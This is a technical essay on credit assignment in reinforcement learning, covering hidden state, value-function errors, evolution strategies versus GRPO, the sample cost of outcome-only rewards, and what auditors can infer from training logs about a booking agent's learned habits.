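Even the best score cannot make up for missing information. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, show how much an agent can lose when just two states look alike. In one state, action A pays 1 and moves the agent to the other state, while B pays −1 and leaves it where it is. In the other state the actions swap roles. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total rewards are:

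| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Sees the state and always chooses correctly | 10 |
| Alternates between A and B | At least 8 |
| Flips a fair coin at every step | 0 |
| Always chooses the same action | At most −8 |

Multiplying the payoffs by any number multiplies these gaps too, so there is no limit to what the agent can lose in absolute terms.

An agent that chooses between the two actions by coin flip does better than one that always takes the same action, because the second agent gets stuck in the state where that action is wrong. Alternating between the actions works even better, but requires the agent to remember its last action. Q-learning looks for one best action per observation, so it cannot learn to choose by coin flip. Policy-gradient methods can learn random policies, and language models already choose their tokens at random.

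Singh and colleagues also analyzed bootstrapping methods in such tasks. They found that TD(0), which is TD learning with $\lambda = 0$, converges, but generally to the wrong values. If two observations both lead to the same look-alike state, TD(0) gives them equal values even when only one of them reliably leads to a reward. Monte Carlo estimates converge to the correct averages in tasks that end. Q-learning has the further problem that its values depend on how the agent behaves during training, as in the blue task.

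*Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Michael Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. But it also cites work by Loch and Singh in which Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that relies more on actual rewards, often performed very well with hidden state. The failures described above are therefore possible but not inevitable in tasks with hidden state.

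### Value errors when nothing is hidden

Learned values can also lead to bad decisions when the agent sees the full state. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2001) gives an example with only two states. State 2 gives a reward of 1 per step and state 1 gives none. From either state, one action leads to state 2 with probability 2/3 and the other leads to state 1 with probability 2/3, so the agent should always choose the first action.

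With a discount factor of 0.9, the true values under this policy are 6 for state 1 and 7 for state 2. Now suppose the critic has a single parameter $w$ and can only predict $2w$ for state 1 and $w$ for state 2. The agent spends a third of its time in state 1, so the critic minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2w-6)^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}(w-7)^2$$

The solution is $w = 13/3$, which gives predictions of about 8.7 for state 1 and 4.3 for state 2. An agent that acts on these values will head for state 1 and earn 1/3 per step instead of 2/3. Any negative $w$ would rank the states correctly, but its predictions would be much less accurate.

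This critic is too simple to represent both values, and training makes its predictions as accurate as possible regardless of which state they rank higher. Bootstrapping is not the cause, because the critic learns from complete returns. A critic that sees only colours is similarly restricted, because it must give both blue states the same value. Better observations would remove that restriction, but the critic could still be too simple.

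Baxter and Bartlett avoid values altogether with a policy gradient called GPOMDP. It needs no access to the hidden state and works on tasks that never end, where the trainer has no episode to score. After each step, the trainer updates a running record $z$ of recent choices and then adds $r_t z_t$ to the gradient estimate:

$$z_{t+1} = \beta z_t + \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, \theta)$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes. Each reward therefore gives credit to all earlier actions, with less credit for older ones. With $\beta = 0.9$ the record reaches back roughly 10 steps, and with $\beta = 0.99$ roughly 100. A larger $\beta$ captures slower effects, but the variance grows as $1/(1-\beta)^2$, so that change multiplies it by about 100.

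### An experiment with ambiguous sensors

The blue task has one pair of look-alike states, whereas de Croon, van Dartel and Postma varied the amount of ambiguity in *Evolutionary Learning Outperforms Reinforcement Learning on Non-Markovian Tasks*. Their agent moves along the bottom of a grid while an object falls for ten time steps. It has to catch small objects and avoid large ones, so random behaviour is right half the time. Four sensors detect whether anything is directly above them. The researchers disabled different sensors and calculated the share of object positions that gave a reading either size could produce. This share ranged from 90% with all sensors working to 100% with some disabled.

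The study compared an evolutionary algorithm with Q-learning, Sarsa(λ) and a Monte Carlo learner, all without memory. It also included random search, which tries 5,000 random policies and keeps the best. The table shows average success for some of the nine sensor arrangements.

| Working sensors | Ambiguous positions | Evolution (%) | Random search (%) | Q-learning (%) | Monte Carlo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
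| All four | 90% | 85.2 | 77.9 | 80.6 | 79.4 |
| Second and fourth | 95% | 76.6 | 75.5 | 71.2 | 67.2 |
| First and fourth | 97.5% | 69.6 | 69.5 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Second and third | 100% | 68.0 | 67.8 | 62.6 | 63.5 |

Evolution beat the three reinforcement-learning methods in all nine arrangements. Its lead in percentage points did not grow steadily with ambiguity, but the best possible score falls as sensors fail, so De Croon and colleagues divided the lead by the gap between evolution's best score and 50%. By this measure, they found that evolution's advantage grew with ambiguity. Their averages give a relative lead over Q-learning of 12% at the lowest level of ambiguity and 32% at 97.5%, but about 22% over four arrangements at 100%.

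Two results complicate the case for evolution. Random search also beat every reinforcement-learning method in seven of the nine arrangements, so evolution succeeded partly because there were few policies to search (only 194,481 with two working sensors). The Monte Carlo learner also did poorly even though it used actual returns, so accurate credit was not enough for good performance.

De Croon and colleagues blame the way the reinforcement-learning methods choose actions. For one arrangement, they tested all 194,481 policies and calculated each action's average success in each sensor state. Every average was between 43% and 53%, so actions that worked well together did not stand out individually. A policy made of the actions with the highest averages succeeded only 51.25% of the time, while the best policy reached 77.5%.

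This calculation exaggerates the problem for a real learner. It averages over all policies, most of them bad, whereas a Monte Carlo learner updates its estimates as its policy improves. The Monte Carlo learner reached 67.2% in that arrangement. The remaining gap is consistent with Pendrith and McGarity's analysis, in which a learner that changes one choice at a time can stop at a policy that it could improve only by changing several choices together.

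Evolution has its own weakness in tasks where success is rare. Barreto and colleagues distinguish tasks in which the agent has to avoid an error from tasks in which it has to reach a goal. In pole balancing, a policy that lasts 20 seconds is better than one that lasts 10, so evolution can rank failed policies. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, every failed policy gets the same score, and evolution amounts to random search until one succeeds. Barreto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a simulated gymnast had to swing its feet above a bar. Evolution never found a policy that worked, while reinforcement learning solved the task easily. The booking task poses the same problem if the agent receives a 1 only for a complete trip.

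### Memory as a remedy

Supporters of step scores reply that designers should fix the agent's description of the state instead of giving up on values. In the blue task, an agent that remembers its starting colour can choose L after red and R after green. It earns $(3+1)/2 = 2.0$, more than any memoryless policy earns. "Blue after red" and "blue after green" are now separate states, so the Markov assumption holds and Q-learning finds this policy if it keeps exploring.

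Episode-level training could do worse than Q-learning here. If the agent stops entering blue from green before it has learned to choose R there, it gets no more experience of "blue after green", and gradient ascent on the episode score can stay at 1.875. Q-learning with continued exploration still tries the move sometimes, learns that R gives a reward of 1, and starts entering blue from green.

Keeping the full history always restores the Markov property, because it includes everything the agent has seen. But histories grow with every step and rarely repeat. Designers can instead estimate the hidden state from past observations, but Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, call these methods notoriously resource-intensive. They also generally need a model of the environment, or enough data to learn one.

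A cheaper option is to learn a short summary. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, train the agent's memory for reward in the same way as its actions. At each step the agent does two things:

1. It samples a new memory state $m_t$ from $\nu_\theta(m_t \mid m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which depends only on the old memory, the last action and the new observation.
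2. It samples an action from $\phi_\theta(a_t \mid m_t)$, which depends only on the memory.

The gradient has the same form as that of REINFORCE, with one extra term:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} Z_t\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \nu_\theta(m_t \mid m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t) + \nabla_\theta \log \phi_\theta(a_t \mid m_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $Z_t$ is the undiscounted return from step $t$. Memory writes get credit just as actions do. If runs go well after the agent stores "red", it becomes more likely to store "red" in that situation. The environment's probabilities drop out of the gradient, as in the earlier whole-episode derivation, so the rewards and observations may depend on the entire history.

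Kar and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks towards zero as training continues, but not that the final policy is a good one. The blue task shows how a learner could get stuck. If the memory doesn't depend on the starting colour and the choice in blue doesn't depend on the memory, changing only one of them doesn't improve the policy. Random initial parameters would normally avoid this exact case. Kar and colleagues' bound on training time also grows with the length of the episode. Doubling the length multiplies the bound's main term by about 11, and offsetting that would take about 128 times as many episodes. This is a worst-case bound, so actual training may be much faster.

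Kar and colleagues tested their method on five small simulated tasks. In one, the agent balances a pole but can see only speeds, not positions. In another, it chooses treatments for patients whose toxicity and resistance to treatment are hidden. Averaged over ten training runs, their method did better on all five tasks than two versions of an earlier approach that trains the memory to predict future observations. They didn't compare it with an ordinary recurrent network trained for reward, which would be a natural alternative. The method's learning curves also fluctuated more on some tasks, which they attribute to the high variance of REINFORCE-style estimates. A critic would reduce this variance, but no efficient way to learn one in their general setting is known, because the values depend on the whole history.

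### What this means for language-model agents

The text so far is a complete state for a language model that only writes text, but when the model uses tools, its next input also depends on files, websites and other people. For example, the transcript may contain a file as the agent read it at step 4, even though another program has since changed it. The agent can find out by reading the file again, which takes another step. But an agent booking a room may have no way to find out how many other customers are about to book the same one.

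A critic that reads the whole run can still learn correct values when facts like these are hidden. Suppose the hotel sells its last room to someone else in 30% of runs, and nothing on the site warns of it. A good critic learns the average of the two cases, which is the correct value given what the agent could know. The scores become noisier, but no action systematically gets the wrong credit. If the hotel becomes busier during training, estimates from earlier runs go out of date. New episode scores reflect the change immediately, but a persistent critic has to relearn its values.

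More serious errors arise when the agent or the trainer discards part of the history. Developers often truncate a long context or keep only the most recent steps. Suppose the booking agent can no longer see which flight it chose when it reaches the hotel form at step 7. A run succeeds 90% of the time if the hotel date matches the flight and never if it doesn't. If the agent chooses each flight half the time, either hotel date succeeds in 45% of runs. The form looks the same after either flight, so one-step bootstrapping gives both flights the same value and the agent doesn't learn to prefer either.

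Training on whole-run scores can work around the missing date. If the policy happens to lean towards daytime flights, the 14th becomes the better date to enter, and entering it makes daytime flights succeed more often. Training can then settle on always taking the daytime flight and entering the 14th, which succeeds 90% of the time. The agent has learned to avoid situations where it would need the lost information, just as the best memoryless policy avoids blue from green.

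Whether an actor-critic method with $\lambda = 0.95$ finds this solution depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a turn, a surprise at step 10 is credited to the flight choice at step 3 with a weight of $0.95^7 \approx 0.70$, so the actual outcome still has a large influence. If a step is a token and a thousand tokens separate the two, the weight is practically zero.

Giving the agent the date is better, because it can then take whichever flight suits the traveller. One way to do this is to lengthen the agent's memory, which raised success rates in He and colleagues' experiments. The agent can also write the landing date into notes that stay in its context. Those notes are ordinary tokens, so GRPO already gives them the run's score, much as Kar and colleagues' method gives credit to memory updates. The score arrives seven turns after the agent writes the note and also reflects everything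 else that happened in the run.

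## How much one score per episode can teach

A single final score has to cover more decisions in a longer run, and Zhang argues that this makes episode-level credit less informative. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse in a 100-turn task with a pass-or-fail reward than in a single-turn task. Whether this estimate is right depends on what the score measures and how much each step affects it.

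### When the return is a sum

Suppose each step earns its own reward, independent of the others and with the same variance $v$. At one step, the trainer wants to know whether action A earns more than action B, and the true difference is $\Delta$. If the agent tries each action in half of $N$ episodes, the estimated difference has a standard error of $2\sqrt{\text{Var}/N}$, where Var is the variance of the score that the trainer uses. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the trainer needs

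$$N = \frac{16\,\text{Var}}{\Delta^2}$$

If the trainer scores the step by its own reward, Var is $v$. If it uses the full return of a $T$-step episode, Var is $Tv$, because the return also includes the rewards of the other $T-1$ steps. $\Delta$ is the same in both cases. With $v = \Delta = 1$ and $T = 100$, the trainer needs 16 episodes with step rewards and 1,600 with full returns. The number of episodes rises by a factor of 100, although the signal-to-noise ratio, $\Delta/\sqrt{\text{Var}}$, falls only by a factor of 10.

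Crediting each step with only the reward that follows it roughly halves the average variance. The variance barely falls for early steps, because nearly all of the return comes after them.

### When the score is pass or fail

A score of 0 or 1 has a variance of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. This never exceeds 1/4, however long the episode, so longer episodes don't necessarily have noisier scores. But each step may have a smaller effect. If each of the $T$ steps shifts the chance of success by $1/T$, the formula gives $N = 4T^2$ episodes, which is 400 for 10 steps and 40,000 for 100.

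Steps don't have to matter equally, though. Suppose instead that every step must be right and the agent succeeds half the time. With 10 steps, it gets any given step wrong in about 7% of runs, and with 100 steps in about 0.7%. A mistake at that step still ruins the run, but it is about ten times rarer, so the number of episodes needed grows roughly in proportion to $T$.

Finally, adding harmless steps to a task does not make the score less informative about the decisive ones. If the booking task gets 90 more harmless steps, the variance of the score stays the same, and a wrong hotel date at step 7 lowers the score by as much as before. The extra steps do add some noise to the training update, because each harmless action also gets credit or blame, and in a shared network this could disturb the choice of date.

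| Type of task | Episodes needed for 100 steps, compared with one | Fall in signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Return is a sum of independent step rewards | 100 times | 10-fold |
| Pass or fail, each step has an effect of $1/T$ | 10,000 times | 100-fold |
| Pass or fail, every step must be right, half of runs succeed | About 70 times | About 8-fold |
| Pass or fail, fixed number of decisive steps | The same | None |

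Zhang's 100-fold estimate is therefore correct if each turn's effect shrinks as $1/T$, but Zhang derives it differently, arguing that the variance of the whole gradient grows as $T \cdot \text{Var}[R]$ because the same noisy score multiplies $T$ actions. That is the total over all actions, and the noise for one action stays at $\text{Var}[R]$. Even the total would lower the ratio only tenfold if the signal stayed the same.

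The estimate also counts a whole reasoning answer as one action, but GRPO assigns credit to tokens. Measured in tokens, the 131,000-token software run mentioned earlier is only about six times as long as DeepSeek-R1's average answer to a competition problem.

Decisive steps may well be a minority, as they were in the search-agent experiment that preceded CARL. If 10 of 100 steps matter and each has an effect of 1/10, the trainer needs 400 episodes instead of 40,000.

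### When the agent almost never succeeds

A pass-or-fail score carries the most information, one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, it carries about 0.08 bits. At that rate, 92% of groups of eight runs contain only failures, and GRPO learns nothing from them because every run's advantage is zero.

Longer episodes can make this much worse. If an untrained agent picks randomly between two actions and must choose correctly at all 20 steps, it succeeds about once in a million runs. With 30 steps, it succeeds about once in a billion. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, warn that when exploration is hard, the number of samples REINFORCE needs can grow exponentially with episode length. They conjecture, but don't prove, that a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions would fix this.

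With a reward for each correct step, the agent would solve the 20-step problem quickly because it could learn each choice separately. Adding a critic trained only on final outcomes would not have this effect, since every outcome in its training data is zero until a run succeeds. Developers of language model agents usually avoid the worst of this problem by starting from a pretrained model that sometimes completes the task.

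### Exploring parameters instead of actions

Evolution strategies (ES) avoid one source of noise that grows with episode length. REINFORCE multiplies the score by a sum of $T$ terms, one for each action. Each term averages zero given the history before it, so the variances of the terms add up. ES multiplies the score by a single noise vector, which the trainer draws before the run starts and which is the same size for 10 steps as for 10,000. If the score is only weakly related to any single action, the noise in one episode's update is roughly proportional to

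$$\text{REINFORCE: } \text{Var}[R]\times T \qquad\qquad \text{ES: } \text{Var}[R]\times d$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI made this argument for ES in 2017, with an algorithm that, according to Sigaud and Stulp, competed with deep reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks. Episode length can still affect ES through $\text{Var}[R]$, which grows with $T$ when the return is a sum.

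Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, turned the comparison into bounds. They asked how many samples a method needs to reach a point where the squared length of the gradient is at most $\epsilon$, meaning that small changes barely improve the policy. With $p$ as the number of dimensions of an action (the number of motors, say), the bounds are of order

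$$\text{parameter exploration: } \frac{d^2}{\epsilon^3} \qquad\qquad \text{action exploration: } \frac{p^2T^4}{\epsilon^4}$$

Making episodes ten times as long multiplies the action bound by 10,000, and making the network ten times as large multiplies the parameter bound by 100. Neither change affects the other bound.

The analysis assumes that the expected score changes smoothly with the parameters and that the total cost of an episode stays below a fixed limit, however long the episode is. A pass-or-fail score meets the second condition. The results are upper bounds on the number of samples needed, so either method may need far fewer. For action exploration, Vemula and colleagues cite work by Tu and Recht showing that some dependence on episode length is unavoidable for linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard class of control problems.

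The experiments agreed with the overall pattern. Action exploration did better than parameter exploration on one-step tasks when the policy had many more parameters than action dimensions, as in classifying handwritten digits with a convolutional network. In simulated control tasks, parameter exploration overtook action exploration as episodes became longer.

### Thirty variants and billions of parameters

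For a model with 3 billion parameters, $d^2$ is about $10^{19}$. Yet Qiu and colleagues successfully trained models of this size with 30 variants per iteration. Hoy and colleagues ran similar experiments using only 9,000 variants in total over 300 iterations.

This doesn't contradict the bound, which has to cover the hardest smooth objectives, including ones where every parameter matters. It shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a pretrained model is to adapt. Along any single direction in parameter space, the noise in the ES update depends on the population size and the variance of the scores, not on the number of parameters. If the score depends on only a few thousand directions, errors in the other billions don't affect it. The drift Hoy and colleagues measured fits this explanation, since nearly all the movement under ES was random and the model still improved.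 Sigaud and Stulp also cite evidence that ES can perform well even when its updates correlate only weakly with the true gradient, though they thought this still needed confirmation in policy search.

The scores in these experiments also had unusually little noise. Qiu and colleagues made each variant choose its most likely token every time, so all differences in score on the same problems came from the parameters. In Vemula and colleagues' analysis, the parameter bound falls from $d^2/\epsilon^3$ to $d^2/\epsilon^2$ when the score has almost no noise. A live hotel site would add noise, because the last room may sell out during one variant's run but not another's.

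Qiu and colleagues' success with 30 variants removes an objection based on model size. But Countdown, the main task in their comparison, takes a single response, so the result doesn't test whether ES works better than GRPO with 100 turns.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

GRPO and ES are only two ways of using episode scores. A trainer who also records the steps in each episode can often work out each step's reward from the totals. For example, suppose three actions have unknown rewards $x$, $y$ and $z$, and three episodes give the totals $x+y=5$, $y+z=4$ and $x+z=3$. The only solution is $x=2$, $y=3$ and $z=1$.

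Efroni and colleagues apply this idea to noisy totals. Each episode gives one equation, in which the total is the sum of each state-action pair's unknown reward times the number of visits to that pair, plus noise. The trainer estimates the rewards from all the equations by least squares, then adds random variation to the estimates so that the agent keeps exploring. The method assumes that the numbers of states $S$ and actions $A$ are limited, that the trainer sees every state and action, and that the average reward at each step depends only on the current state and action.

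They measure regret, the total reward lost over $N$ episodes compared with always using the best policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, and if $SA$ is at least $T$, their practical algorithm has a regret of at most

$$S^2A^{3/2}T^{3/2}\sqrt{N}$$

The best possible rate with step rewards is $T\sqrt{SAN}$. By these bounds, reducing the average loss per episode to a given level therefore takes $S^3A^2T$ times as many episodes with one score per episode as with step rewards. Episode length contributes only a factor of $T$, as in the calculation for summed rewards. The remaining $S^3A^2$ may be partly due to a loose analysis, and Efroni and colleagues leave open whether their bound can be improved.

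The reward need not be a sum. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study an agent that receives only a label of success or failure. They assume that the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success} \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot\phi(\tau)}}$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is a known list of features of the episode and $w$ is an unknown list of weights. Their algorithm's regret also grows as $\sqrt{N}$, so the average loss per episode goes to zero, and it grows only polynomially with episode length. But the bound includes a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the weights, and choosing the next policy may take too much computation. A faster version needs further assumptions about the features and how easily the agent can explore them.

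In this setting, the best action can depend on earlier parts of the episode even when the agent observes the full state. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so an agent that has done well so far should avoid risks, while one that is far behind should gamble. A critic given only the current state would not account for this difference.

### Is outcome supervision statistically harder?

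Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether a trainer with logged episodes loses much by having only their total rewards. They fit a model of step rewards to the totals, use it to label every step, and pass the labelled data to any algorithm that expects step rewards. For a new policy $\pi$ and $N$ logged episodes, the error in its estimated performance is at most of order

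$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log|\mathcal{R}|}{N}}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward models, which must include the true one. $C$ measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state to how often the logged policy did.

Episode totals can reveal errors in the fitted rewards when different routes lead into and out of the same state. Suppose the model overvalues a search page by 0.2 and undervalues a payment page by 0.2. If every run contained both pages, the errors would cancel and the totals would be right. But when routes share a state, some runs contain one page without the other, and their predicted totals are off by 0.2. This argument needs the Markov assumption, since what follows a shared state must not depend on how the agent reached it.

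Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in the episode length $T$. Those factors can still be large at 100 steps. Under their bound, the number of episodes grows as $T^3$, so going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies it by 1,000.

A bigger problem for language models is that $C$ can grow exponentially with the number of steps when the state is the full transcript. Suppose the logged agent chose correctly half the time at each of 100 steps, and the new policy always does. If the state doesn't record earlier actions, the new policy takes each correct action only twice as often as the logged agent did, so $C = 2$. If the state is the full transcript, only one logged run in $2^{100}$ matches the new policy's run, so $C$ is about $10^{30}$. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, with token-level states, their coverage condition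 reduces to coverage of whole trajectories. Outcome and process supervision may still be equivalent then, but the guarantees for both become too weak to be useful.

They also study a trainer who can sample continuations from any step, as VinePPO does. Using any policy's advantages as step rewards preserves the best policy, because the advantages along a run add up, on average, to the difference in performance between the policy that made the run and the policy that defines the advantages. Using $Q$-values instead can produce a worse policy, because their sum counts the same future success at every step, so an agent can gain by staying in promising positions.

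### Exploration with outcome rewards

Logged data may not cover what a better policy would do. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that chooses its own episodes and sees only the total reward of each. The paper's algorithm looks for a value function and a reward model that fit past episodes and predict a high return, then tries the resulting policy. Fitting the reward model first and exploring afterwards can fail completely, because an error in the model may keep the agent away from the episodes that would correct it.

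To get within $\epsilon$ of the best policy, the algorithm needs about $C_{\text{cov}}\,T^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes, multiplied by a term for the complexity of the function classes. $C_{\text{cov}}$, the coverability, is small when a single dataset could cover everything the candidate policies do. The bound requires the value and reward classes to contain good approximations to the true functions and to the results of updating one value estimate from another. It is within a factor of about $T$ of the bound for a comparable method that uses step rewards. Long transcripts that never repeat remain difficult, because no dataset of manageable size covers them.

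Chen and colleagues also prove that learning from outcome rewards can take exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards, even when each episode has only two steps. In their example, the reward at each step depends on $d$ unknown numbers, and the agent already knows how its actions change the state. About $d^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough if the agent sees the reward at each step, but any algorithm that sees only the total needs a number that grows exponentially with $d$. The task is as hard as a known search problem in which the score is flat except in a small region around the answer. Even a short episode's total can therefore be hard to learn from, because adding two rewards can hide a pattern that each would have revealed separately.

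None of these guarantees applies to GRPO. The algorithms they cover record every state and action and use the episode totals to infer which ones matter, whereas GRPO copies the total to every token. The positive results are therefore better evidence for collecting only one score per episode than for spreading that score evenly over the steps.

### Evidence from long tasks

Zhang cites two experiments as evidence that episode-level credit fails on multi-turn tasks. The first is ArCHer (Zhou et al., 2024), which trains a critic by temporal-difference learning and assigns credit to turns and to the tokens within them. According to Zhang, it learned effective multi-turn policies where standard PPO with episode-level rewards did not. But ArCHer's critic is off-policy, so it can keep learning from earlier policies' runs, which PPO normally discards. Part of ArCHer's advantage may therefore come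 from reusing data, and the comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of finer credit.

In the other experiment, Wang and colleagues (2025) described an "echo trap" in which agents trained with episode-level credit settled into repetitive behaviour. Zhang attributes this to a signal too noisy to distinguish productive actions from redundant ones. Noise alone doesn't favour repetition over other behaviour, but the way GRPO spreads credit could. Like the needless reading about airport parking, repetition gets credit whenever a run succeeds, so later runs may contain more of it. Larger batches would help separate these explanations, because averaging over more episodes should reduce the repetition if noise is the main cause.

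Batch size made a large difference in the 2026 experiments by Wei and colleagues. In Pendulum, the batch that GRPO needed to overtake a heavily bootstrapped PPO grew faster than the square of the episode length. The critic's errors also affect when GRPO overtakes PPO, so this growth is not a direct measure of GRPO's noise, but it confirms that learning from episode scores can need much larger batches as episodes get longer.

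Language-model agents have suffered less from training on outcomes alone. In the ALFWorld tests described earlier, agents trained this way still completed between 56% and 86% of tasks, although adding step credit raised success with the same number of runs.

Wei and colleagues give the best estimate of how much extra training episode scores require, because they recorded GPU time as well as episodes on their terminal tasks. GRPO needed about four times the episodes and GPU time to match PPO trained on small batches. That probably overstates the extra training required, since PPO's critic had access to the grading tests and the difference disappeared with the largest batches.

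## What an auditor can learn when steps are hidden

An auditor usually wants to know why an agent improved, even if its trainer is content not to know. Suppose the booking agent has learned to reserve two rooms and cancel one later, which sometimes costs the traveller a fee. Someone outside the training team may want to know whether training rewarded this habit and whether the habit caused a particular bad trip. The answers depend on what records the developer kept and on whether anyone can rerun the trip from the middle.

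### What each method leaves behind

To train with evolution strategies (ES), Qiu and colleagues needed only a score for each finished response. With GRPO, the training software has to process all the tokens, even if no person or grader reads them.

| Method | What the trainer must have | What record it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| ES | A score for each variant of the model | Random seeds and scores |
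| GRPO | Every sampled token, its probability, and the run's score | Full transcripts with one score each |
| Learned critic | The same, plus a second network | Transcripts with a predicted return at every token |
| Process reward model | Readable steps with clear boundaries, and labels to learn from | A score for each step, and the labels |
| Repeated continuations | A way to restart from a step, and a grader for each completion | The outcomes of several continuations from each step |

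The ES record is the smallest. With 30 variants in each of 300 iterations, it holds 9,000 seeds and 9,000 scores, about 144 kilobytes at eight bytes per number. Each seed regenerates its variant's noise, so an auditor who also has the starting model and the learning rate can recompute every update, apart from rounding differences, and check whether the finished model came from those scores.

An auditor can't tell from the log of scores alone which behaviour earned them. If variant 17 scored 0.8 on a hotel-booking task, the log doesn't show whether it reserved two rooms. The auditor could rebuild variant 17 and run it again. Qiu and colleagues' variants always choose their most likely token, so on a maths problem the rebuilt variant should answer much as it did before. On a live hotel site, though, it would meet different prices and different rooms. Comparing the model before and after an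 update wouldn't help much either, because Hoy and colleagues found that nearly all of the change in the model under evolution strategies (ES) was random drift.

### What happens to rejected actions

An auditor may also want to know how bad the alternatives were. A Q-table shows this because it stores a value for every action in every state. In Moriarty and colleagues' five-by-five grid, moving right from the square above the −5 has a value of 15 and moving down has a value of 8, a difference of 7. The table still holds both values long after the agent has stopped moving down.

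Moriarty and colleagues built a similar table from their population of five evolved policies by averaging the fitness of the policies that choose each move. For the same square, the table gives 12 for moving right and a question mark for moving down, because no surviving policy moves down from that square. Eight of the table's 50 entries are question marks.

Some of the filled entries are more misleading than the gaps. For the −5 square, the population's table gives 17 for moving down and 11 for moving right, but the true values are 1 and 7. The table is wrong because none of the five routes through the grid enters that square. The 17 comes from a policy that has "down" stored for the square but earned its score on other squares.

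Mutations can also make the stored action for a rarely visited state drift towards a random choice, so an auditor reading an evolved policy can't assume that training favoured that action. If an evolved booking agent pays twice after an unusual error message, the behaviour may have come from random mutation and never been tested in training.

Modern step-level methods lose some of the Q-table's advantage. Moriarty and colleagues point out that a neural network that stores values can also lose information about rare states, because updates from common states overwrite it. The critic in PPO usually predicts only the value of a state, so it has no entry for an action the agent didn't take.

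### Measuring the effect of one step

Zhang's survey sets out when someone can measure what a step did. Let $a$ be the action that the agent took, $a'$ an alternative, and $z$ the complete state just before the step, including the website and the agent's internal state. The effect of the step is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid z, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid z, a']$$

To estimate $\Delta$, the auditor restores $z$, takes action $a$ and lets the run finish, then restores $z$ again and does the same with $a'$. Zhang's first proposition is that the average difference over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$. Both actions must be possible in $z$, and both branches must use the same time limit, grader, treatment of chance events and policy for the remaining steps.

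Suppose the auditor restores the hotel form at step 7, with the overnight flight already booked. Out of 100 runs with each date, none succeed with the wrong date and 90 succeed with the right one, so the wrong date has an effect of −0.9. Its advantage, calculated earlier, was −0.6. Both numbers are correct, because the effect compares the wrong date with the right date, while the advantage compares it with the average over the policy's choices, and the policy picks the right date two times in three.

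### When the logs cannot even give the sign

An auditor who can't restore anything has only the logs. Zhang's second proposition is that the auditor may be unable to tell even whether an action helped or harmed, no matter how many text logs there are. The proof is a small example, which fits the booking task if the hotel site accepts cards or vouchers.

A notice on the payment page recommends the card half the time ($Z = 0$) and the voucher half the time ($Z = 1$). The agent always follows the notice, and every payment goes through. The log records the payment method and the result but not the notice. The table shows two worlds that would produce this log. A 1 means the payment would succeed, and an asterisk marks the cases that occur.

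| World and action | Z = 0 | Z = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A, card | 1* | 0 | 0.5 |
| World A, voucher | 1 | 1* | 1 |
| World B, card | 1* | 1 | 1 |
| World B, voucher | 0 | 1* | 0.5 |

Choosing the voucher instead of the card raises the success rate by 1/2 in world A and lowers it by 1/2 in world B. The logs are the same in both worlds, with half card, half voucher and no failures. The cases that would distinguish the worlds never happen, so no statistical method can determine from the log whether the voucher raises or lowers the success rate.

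If the agent instead ignores the notice and chooses the payment method by coin flip, each combination of notice and payment method occurs in a quarter of runs. In world A the card fails half the time and the voucher never does, and in world B the reverse is true. The auditor still can't see the notice but no longer needs to, because the coin is independent of $Z$ and so the card runs and voucher runs contain the same mix of notices. One failure is enough to tell the worlds apart, and the chance of seeing none in 16 runs is about 1%.

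Zhang requires two conditions for logged data in general. Among runs with the same recorded state, the choice of action must be unrelated to how each action would have turned out (exchangeability), and every action under comparison must sometimes occur (positivity). A language model that samples its tokens partly meets these conditions. If the log contains everything the model saw, hidden facts about the website can have influenced its choice only through what was logged, and the rest is chance with known probabilities. The conditions fail when the log omits something the agent used, like the notice, or when the agent makes the same choice almost every time.

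In the payment example, training can succeed without resolving any of this. Following the notice scores 1 in both worlds, and no policy can score higher. A learner that tries several policies and keeps the best can select this one without determining what the voucher would have done on the other days. If earlier policies produced some failures, a developer who used ES might have recorded them only as slightly lower scores.

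### Explanation or prediction

Zhang sorts claims about a step's credit into four tiers, according to the evidence for them:

1. *Restored-interventional*: someone restored the state, changed the action and ran the rest.
2. *Observational-causal*: someone compared logged actions and gave reasons to believe that exchangeability and positivity hold.
3. *Model-relative counterfactual*: a model estimated what would have happened. C3, a 2026 method, replaces a turn with a default one and typically has a language model work out how the run might have ended.
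4. *Predictive or proxy*: a score goes along with success or looks sensible, but nobody has compared it with real interventions. Scores from critics and process reward models belong here until someone makes that comparison.

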